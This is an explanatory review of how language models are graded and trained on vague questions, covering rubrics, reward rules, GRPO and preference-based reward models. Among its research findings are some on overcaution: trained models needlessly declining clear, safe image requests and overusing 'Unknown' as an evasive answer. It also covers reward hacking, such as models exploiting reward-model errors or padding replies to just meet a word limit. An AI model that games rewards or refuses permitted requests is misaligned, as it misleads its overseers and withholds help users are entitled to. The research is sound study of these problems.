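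The point about scale applies to model graders because a single grader can apply one cut-off to a million replies without leaving any sign of disagreement. When a hundred human raters split 70 to 30 over a reply, their ratings at least show that they disagree. The lack of a procedure is easier to fix, since a developer can publish the grader's cut-offs and invite objections.

The complaint is hard to test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which several models applied written principles from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to various scenarios. In 85% of the scenarios, the models disagreed about what counts as benefiting humanity. The experimenters wanted to refine the rules until the models agreed, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think the disagreement reflects several defensible moral positions. They add that full agreement might have been more troubling, because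 it would have created a false consensus. If agreement and disagreement can both be signs of the problem, someone who makes the complaint has to show separately that the concept has several legitimate readings.

One remedy they mention is a content moderation system that judges each case under several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. Rhodes's results suggest this would miss many borderline cases, since two of the four models were about as stable on disputed requirements as on clear ones, or more so. Comparing different models would catch more, but that isn't reliable either, because all four models called decidable seven of the credit agent's requirements that the reference labels marked as needing judgement.

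### Whether a more detailed rubric helps

Writing a longer rubric may not resolve disagreement between graders, because a definition can remove a word's ambiguity and still leave it vague. Gur-Arieh and colleagues showed this with "harmful".

Suppose a rubric for descriptions of missing people gives a point for calling a man tall if he is tall. Defining "tall" as "noticeably above average" doesn't help much, because "noticeably" is also vague. Giving examples, such as a man of 190 cm who is tall and a man of 170 cm who isn't, leaves the heights in between unclear. Defining "tall" as "180 cm or more" replaces the vague question with an exact one, but a model then loses the point for calling a man of 179 cm tall, which is ordinary English.

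Rhodes tested a longer rubric with a four-step procedure, five rules for difficult cases and eight worked examples. The table shows the share of requirements on which the four models did not all agree.

| Source of the requirements | Original rubric | Longer rubric |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 65% | 34% |
| FINRA | 52% | 32% |
| Credit agent's rules | 33% | 33% |

Even the unchanged figure for the credit agent hides some movement, because 12 requirements became disputed while 12 others stopped being disputed.

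On the regulatory texts, the longer rubric led the models to agree unanimously on 71 requirements they had previously disputed. These labels matched the reference labels 58% of the time, a modest improvement on the 49% for the models' earlier majority vote on the same requirements. The match rate was 89% for requirements on which the models had agreed under the original rubric, but those were easier from the start. Answering "decidable" for all 71 would have matched 75% of the time. In 29 of the 30 mismatches, the models had agreed on "judgment" when the reference label was "decidable".

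Rhodes then replaced the eight worked examples with eight others that were just as correct, which raised the match with the reference labels from 58% to 76%. Of the disputed requirements that at least one version of the longer rubric settled, both versions settled only 63%. If these requirements have right labels, a rubric writer has no obvious way to tell which examples will lead models to them. If they are borderline, each set of examples results in one of several admissible boundaries. A developer can measure the effect by writing several equally good versions of a rubric and counting how many verdicts change. There is then a stronger case for giving a full mark to an answer that passes under every version than to one that passes under only some.

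Psychiatry had similar trouble with detailed criteria. Rhodes notes that psychiatrists adopted explicit rules and structured interviews because they often disagreed about diagnoses. In field trials of the DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, agreement was still only 0.20 to 0.39 for six diagnoses and below 0.20 for three others.

Adding detail to a rubric is still worthwhile when an exact rule serves the purpose, for example when a developer replaces "concise" with a limit of 100 words. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as effective for choosing a grader as three ratings per item on an underspecified one.

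Developers can also split a rubric into separate criteria to at least see which ones cause problems. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes software that calls a model separately for each criterion. When two model graders assessed research reports this way, they disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that called for critical analysis, but on 14 to 15% of those about listing items or going into depth.

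In another test, a model grader rated 100 synthetic chatbot conversations on four scales, including helpfulness. It matched the reference rating exactly 38 to 58% of the time and was within one step 85 to 93% of the time. If neighbouring levels have no clear boundary, a rating that is one step off deserves partial credit. But the grader also used the ends of the scales too often, so vagueness doesn't explain all the mismatches.

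The software lets a grader reply that it can't assess a criterion. This reply is meant for submissions with too little information, but a grader could easily give it for a borderline case too, and the developer's settings would then determine the score. Suppose a rubric has four equally weighted criteria, and an answer clearly meets three but is borderline on the fourth. The answer scores 1 if the software skips the fourth criterion and 0.75 if it counts it as zero. With a separate "borderline" verdict worth half a point, the answer would score 0.875, and the software could still skip criteria when the grader lacks information.

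## Training rewards for vague questions

A poor scoring rule makes test results misleading, but a reader who knows its faults can allow for them, whereas using the rule as a training reward changes the model. Reinforcement learning makes answers that receive above-average rewards more frequent, so even a small advantage can, over thousands of training steps, lead a model to give the same answer every time.

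### Matching an annotator drawn at random

Suppose a developer asks a model whether a man of 182 cm is tall, picks an annotator at random, and gives a reward of 1 if the model's answer matches the annotator's and 0 otherwise. Seven in ten annotators say yes and the rest say no. On average, "yes" earns 0.7 and "no" earns 0.3. "He's a borderline case" earns 0, because the annotators could only answer yes or no.

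If 70% of annotators answer "yes" and the reward is 1 for matching a randomly chosen annotator and 0 otherwise, a model that says "yes" with probability q and "no" otherwise earns 0.3 + 0.4q on average. It earns 0.58 if it copies the annotators' split (q = 0.7) and 0.70 if it always says "yes", so training teaches it to always say "yes". Making the reward the share of annotators who agree with the answer reduces noise, since "yes" then earns exactly 0.7 each time, but "yes" is still the best answer.

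Training also makes the model answer "borderline" less often, and this can be hard to undo. Reinforcement learning works only on answers the model produces, so rewarding "borderline" later has little effect if the model almost never gives that answer. The developer would first have to teach the answer in another way, such as with written examples.

A developer can teach a model how opinion is split by asking it what share of people would say yes and scoring its estimate with a proper scoring rule. For example, the reward can be 1 minus the Brier score against one random annotator's answer. If 70% of people would say yes, an estimate of 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while an estimate of 1 earns 0.70. Each training question needs only one annotator's answer, because the model can learn the share from many similar questions.

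### How a common training method undoes this

A proper scoring rule can still fail if the training method distorts it. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model answers each question several times. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in its standard form, divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a model gives two answers about the 182 cm man, stating 0.7 in one and 0.9 in the other. The last two columns show how far the reward for 0.9 is from the average of the two rewards, before and after the division.

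| Annotator's answer | Reward for 0.7 | Reward for 0.9 | 0.9 against the average | After dividing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (70% of the time) | 0.91 | 0.99 | +0.04 | +1 |
| No (30% of the time) | 0.51 | 0.19 | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.75 | −0.02 | +0.4 |

Training should discourage 0.9, and it does so without the division. The division makes a large loss count no more than a small gain, so training encourages 0.9 because it gains more often than it loses.

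*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) demonstrated the problem on artificial questions with known probabilities. It used a different proper rule, the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Standard GRPO drove the predictions to 0.01 or 0.99, the lowest and highest values available. The average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without the division. Predictions were on the correct side of 0.5 equally often in both cases, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the fault. The results were similar for a 4-billion-parameter language model that predicted the results of gene experiments, with a gap of 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it.

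*AlphaBet* (2026) confirms the effect in models that forecast events. Dividing by the standard deviation made forecasts worse under both the Brier and the logarithmic score, regardless of which one the model was trained on, but left accuracy about the same.

Neither study used vague questions, but a single random vote on "tall" creates the same conditions. The simplest remedy is not to divide by the standard deviation. A developer who has surveyed many people can instead score the stated number against the surveyed share. Every answer in the group then has the same fixed target, so if that share is 0.7, the division can't give an answer of 0.9 a higher reward than an answer of 0.7.

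### Learning a reward from split preferences

Developers often have no answer key and instead ask people which of two replies they prefer. They then train a reward model, which gives each reply a score, to predict these choices. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If replies A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), the probability that someone prefers A is

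1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose 70% of raters prefer "Yes, he's tall" to "No, he isn't". The reward gap that fits this split is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If a developer stores only the majority's choice, the reward model is trained as if "yes" always wins, and no finite gap fits that perfectly. A soft label records the 70% instead. The table shows the loss that training minimizes.

| Reward gap | Implied share preferring "yes" | Loss with majority label | Loss with soft label |
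|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.01 | 1.51 |

A larger gap always lowers the loss with the majority label, so only other training examples or stopping early limit the gap, whereas the loss with the soft label is lowest at 0.85. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues for soft labels in general, on the grounds that a single label per item forces a model to express false confidence about unclear cases.

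An accurate reward model doesn't solve the random annotator problem, though. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that if 51% of people prefer one reply and the reward model reflects this exactly, maximising the reward still produces that reply every time.

In practice, developers also penalise a model for moving away from its starting behaviour. With a penalty of weight β, the best odds of "yes" against "no" are

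starting odds × e^(reward gap / β).

For the gap of 0.85, this gives the following probabilities of "yes":

| Probability of "yes" before training | After training, β = 1 | After training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | Over 0.999 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | Over 0.999 |

The model reproduces the 70/30 split only if it starts out balanced and β is 1. Xiao and colleagues found that the models they trained rarely started out balanced. One of two replies to the same prompt was usually far more likely than the other, perhaps because the replies differed in length.

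One method replaces the penalty with a bonus for varied replies, which in theory makes a model's replies match the reward model's preferences exactly. Applying the bonus to every reply made one small model produce nonsense, so the method limits it to replies to which the starting model assigns a reasonably high probability. This limited version reduced the mismatch with the reward model by 29% and 41% on two models that are now old.

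Matching the split fits Williams's view that someone facing a borderline case should choose at random in proportion to the admissible cut-offs. But each user still gets only a "yes" or "no", so no user learns that the man is a borderline case, and three in ten are told that he isn't tall.

Training on preference data can reward the borderline answer if the developer includes it among the replies that raters compare. If 60% of raters preferred "He's a borderline case" to "Yes, he's tall", the borderline answer's reward would be about 0.41 higher, and training would favour it. If most raters found it unhelpful, training would remove it. The result therefore depends on what raters like, which may differ from what they think is correct.

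### Ties

Raters can also say that two replies are equally good. The basic Bradley–Terry model does not allow ties, but statisticians extended it in 1967 and 1970 to give ties their own probability. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) applies both extensions to language models, with settings that make two equally good replies tie half the time. With that setting, the 1970 version gives a tie a probability of 48% at a reward gap of 0.85 and 30% at a gap of 3.

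*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that ignoring ties distorts estimates of how strongly people prefer one reply to another. It did not test this on human preference data with ties because such data are expensive to collect.

If a rater calls a tie between "yes" and "no" for the 182 cm man, that suggests the rater would accept either answer. But raters may also call a tie because the replies are equally bad, so a tie alone doesn't show that a question is vague.

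### Reward models that predict a variance

A soft label shrinks the reward gap between two replies, but a small gap can mean either that the replies are nearly equal in quality or that people disagree strongly. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore train a reward model to predict both an average reward and a standard deviation for each reply.

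Preferences alone can't determine both the average and the standard deviation of a reply's reward. A 70/30 split between two replies implies a difference of 0.74 between their average rewards if each has a standard deviation of 1, but a difference of 1.48 if each has a standard deviation of 2. To set the scale, Fang and colleagues add two labels to each reply, one for whether its quality is above a low threshold and one for whether it is above a high threshold. Another reward model or a language model acting as a judge provides these labels.

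They used four datasets with split votes. Three contain human votes on pairs of chatbot replies, and the fourth contains votes from ten reward models. The table shows results for two of the human datasets, with reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter language model and tested on RewardBench, a benchmark of paired replies. The last row gives the range for three sources of threshold labels.

| Reward model | MultiPref, accuracy | MultiPref, Brier score | HelpSteer2, accuracy | HelpSteer2, Brier score |
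|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 69.0% | 0.244 | 85.1% | 0.141 |
| Bradley–Terry, soft labels | 72.6% | 0.203 | 87.1% | 0.130 |
| Average and variance | 78.3% | 0.178 | 88.2% | 0.119 |
| The same with threshold labels | 80.7–83.1% | 0.151–0.164 | 87.6–88.8% | 0.117–0.132 |

The threshold labels helped on MultiPref but made little difference on HelpSteer2. Some of the gain may come from the source of the labels, since the reward model that supplied one of the three sets scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself. Soft labels can also do worse than majority labels. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref reached 58.6% accuracy with majority labels and 44.7% with soft labels.

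Fang and colleagues then used the reward models to train a small language model and judged its replies with a larger reward model. Training against majority labels soon made the replies worse because the model learned to exploit errors in the reward. The version with a variance but no threshold labels failed in the same way, but the version with threshold labels stayed stable.

In a separate test, they got better results when they chose among several replies using a cautious estimate of the reward instead of the average. This method could select a borderline answer over one with a higher average reward. Suppose "yes" has an average reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, while "borderline" has an average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.3. At the 25th percentile, "yes" gets 0.33 and "borderline" gets 0.60. If raters disagreed as much about "borderline" as about "yes", "borderline"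 would lose this advantage.

Fang and colleagues count a tie as half a vote for each side and discard every pair that splits exactly 50/50, so the datasets lack the cases that matter most for a vague question. In the running example, this rule would remove the 180 cm man, who meets exactly five of the ten cut-offs. The predicted variance also doesn't show why people disagree.

*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that predicts a distribution of ratings, which can have several peaks. It predicts multiple peaks more often for replies on which human ratings are more divided. The shape of the distribution can distinguish raters split into two opposed camps from raters who are generally unenthusiastic, which a single variance can't do.

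*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) takes the opposite approach and treats conflicting votes as noisy readings of one true preference. Its method estimates each annotator's reliability and accounts for it in training. This makes sense for careless mistakes, but it could treat an annotator who calls men tall only if they are at least 184 cm as biased, even though her cut-off is admissible.

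### Whether reasoning helps models predict disagreement

To state the share of people who would say yes, a model has to know how people disagree, and training on questions with definite answers may not teach it this. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek's R1 models with ordinary chat models, both with and without written reasoning. DeepSeek trained the largest R1 model with rewards for verifiably correct answers and the smaller ones to imitate it.

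The researchers asked each model what share of annotators would give a certain label. The table shows the average distance between the model's estimate and the real share (lower is better) on the items that divided people most, with no worked examples in the prompt. The last column is for ModernBERT, a much smaller model that Ni and colleagues trained on the shares themselves, using squared error.

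| Task | Chat, no reasoning | Chat, with reasoning | R1 | ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred chatbot reply | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Hate speech | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Positive emotion | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Negative emotion | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Reasoning helped the chat models on every task. The R1 models did worse than chat models that reasoned, but on four of the five tasks they did better than chat models that didn't reason. When the prompts included worked examples, the R1 models lost most of that advantage. Making them reason for longer rarely helped.

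Ni and colleagues looked at 40 items on which the largest R1 model and its chat counterpart gave different predictions. The R1 model usually assumed that everyone would apply the labelling instructions in the same way, while the chat model took people's different backgrounds into account. Training on mathematics and code could plausibly cause this difference, but the two kinds of model differ in more than their rewards, so the comparison can't show that the rewards caused it.

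The researchers chose items on which between a third and a half of annotators were in the minority, so a program that always answered 0.5 would have had an average error of at most 0.17. Every language model in the table had a higher average error than that. ModernBERT's error of 0.09 on chatbot replies overstates its skill, because on a random sample its predictions had almost no correlation with how much people disagreed, though it did find disputed items in the other tasks.

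The study covers disagreement in general, and vagueness is only one of its causes.

### Rewards for covering every reading

In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained a model to list several readings of a request, each with its own answer. For example, in "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. If a request is ambiguous, the reward is the share of valid answers that the model covers. If the request is clear, the reward is the share of the model's answers that are valid, so invented readings lower the reward.

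On ambiguous database requests like this one, their 4-billion-parameter model gave every valid answer 74.1% of the time. The same model did so 3.8% of the time with instructions but no training, and 58.8% of the time after training on written examples. On ambiguous questions about a passage of text, the share rose from 45.5% to 61.0%.

The penalty for invented readings worked less well. On clear questions about a passage, 40.7% of the model's answers were valid after training, compared with 40.6% before. Three in four training examples were ambiguous, which may have taught the model to list too many readings.

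This study is about ambiguity, and listing readings works less well for vagueness. "List recent courses" could have a different answer for every possible cut-off date. But the question of whether a man is tall has only two verdicts, so a model could give both: "Yes if the cut-off is 182 cm or below, no if it's higher." Under this reward, that answer would earn 1 for a man of 182 cm, and a plain "yes" would earn 0.5. For a man of 200 cm, who is clearly tall, an answer with both verdicts would earn 0.5 and a plain "yes" would earn 1. A model that gets the clear cases right should therefore give both verdicts only if it thinks the case is more than 50% likely to be borderline.

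### Rewarding each step

*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) rewarded separate steps of a model's reasoning. The model first describes an image and then judges whether it shows enough to support a confident answer. In one example, the image shows unlabelled capsules and the user assumes they are vitamins. A model might describe the capsules correctly and then wrongly declare them safe. Rewarding each step can show which one failed, unlike rewarding the outcome alone.

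Reddy and colleagues trained the reward model on 3,000 examples of reasoning, some with a deliberate error in one of the two steps. They then trained two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, and tested both on 931 unclear images. A reply counted as correct only if the model declined to answer because the image was unclear.

| Training | Qwen, unclear images | Qwen, clear images | Gemma, unclear images | Gemma, clear images |
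|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 48.66% | 47.42% | 58.97% | 60.08% |
| Reward for the outcome | 48.34% | 54.67% | 55.42% | 62.58% |
| Reward for each step | 61.55% | 54.08% | 63.59% | 63.17% |

Both rewards improved the models by similar amounts on clear images, but only the reward for each step helped on unclear ones. The results come from single training runs. GPT-5.4 helped select the unclear images and also judged the replies, with no check by human annotators.

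These images lack evidence, which is different from vagueness, because a laboratory test could identify what is in the capsules. But separating the steps would also suit vague questions. A model shown a man beside a measuring scale could first read his height and then judge whether he is borderline tall. If it misread 195 cm as 182 cm and then called him borderline, the reward could penalise the reading but not the judgement.

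### Answers that just pass a threshold

A sharp cut-off in a reward is most dangerous when the model controls the quantity the reward measures. A model can change the length of its reply, for example, but not a man's height. Suppose a developer turns "concise" into a limit of 100 words. A reply within the limit earns 1 point, and every ten words of detail earn another 0.05, up to 150 words. The highest-scoring reply then has exactly 100 words, so the model has no incentive to stop at 80.

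The developer could instead average over five limits of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 words. Going from 80 to 90 words now gains 0.05 for detail but loses 0.2, because the reply exceeds the 80-word limit. The highest-scoring reply has 80 words, which is concise under every limit. If ten more words of detail earned more than 0.2, the model would score higher by ignoring the limits, so averaging helps only when the other rewards are small enough.

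No experiment described here tests exactly this problem in language models. The closest is in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), which reduced rewards wherever simulated annotators disagreed or the learning program's own estimates of future reward differed. This cut the exploitation of faulty rewards by up to 93.6% in simple grid worlds and simulated robot control. The method assumes that rewards are less trustworthy where there is more disagreement. But with a fixed limit of 100 words, every grader who counts the words gets the same result, so annotator disagreement would not reveal any fault in the reward.

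*Judging the Judges* (2026) proposes a related remedy for rewards based on rubrics. If two model graders strongly disagree about a reply, the method replaces its reward with the average reward of the other replies in the group, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. This could stop training from pushing the model towards "yes" in the case of the 182 cm man. It wouldn't teach the model to say "borderline", and it wouldn't help if both graders used the same arbitrary cut-off. Training would also fail to discourage bad replies that the graders strongly disagree about.

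### Rewards that invite evasion

Rewarding borderline answers can also teach a model to overuse them, and two of these experiments show signs of this. Saparina and Lapata's model sometimes offered "The question is ambiguous" as a reading, with "Unknown" as the answer. "Unknown" was a valid answer to some training questions, and the model learned to use it too often.

Reddy and colleagues measured evasion directly by counting how often the Qwen model declined to answer on the grounds that an image was unclear. They used different criteria for this count than for their main results.

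| Training | Declined on unclear images | Declined on clear, safe images |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 21.8% | 0.26% |
| Reward for the outcome | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Reward for each step | 91.1% | 4.84% |

The reward for each step did better on both measures, but declining even 4.84% of clear requests can be a lot when most requests are clear. If 95 of 100 requests were clear and five were not, the model would decline about nine, half of them needlessly. With the outcome reward, it would decline about 15, 11 of them needlessly. A developer should check these rates on a realistic mix of requests, because training sets usually contain far more unclear cases than ordinary use does.

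Asking the model for the share of people who would call a man tall, instead of accepting the word "borderline", lowers the score for evasion without a separate penalty. A model that always states 0.5 has a squared error of only 0.04 for the man of 182 cm, where the share is 0.7, but 0.25 for a man of 150 or 200 cm, where the share is 0 or 1. The developer still has to turn the number into words for users, and could check the wording by asking people what share they would infer from "He's on the tall side, but not everyone would call him tall".
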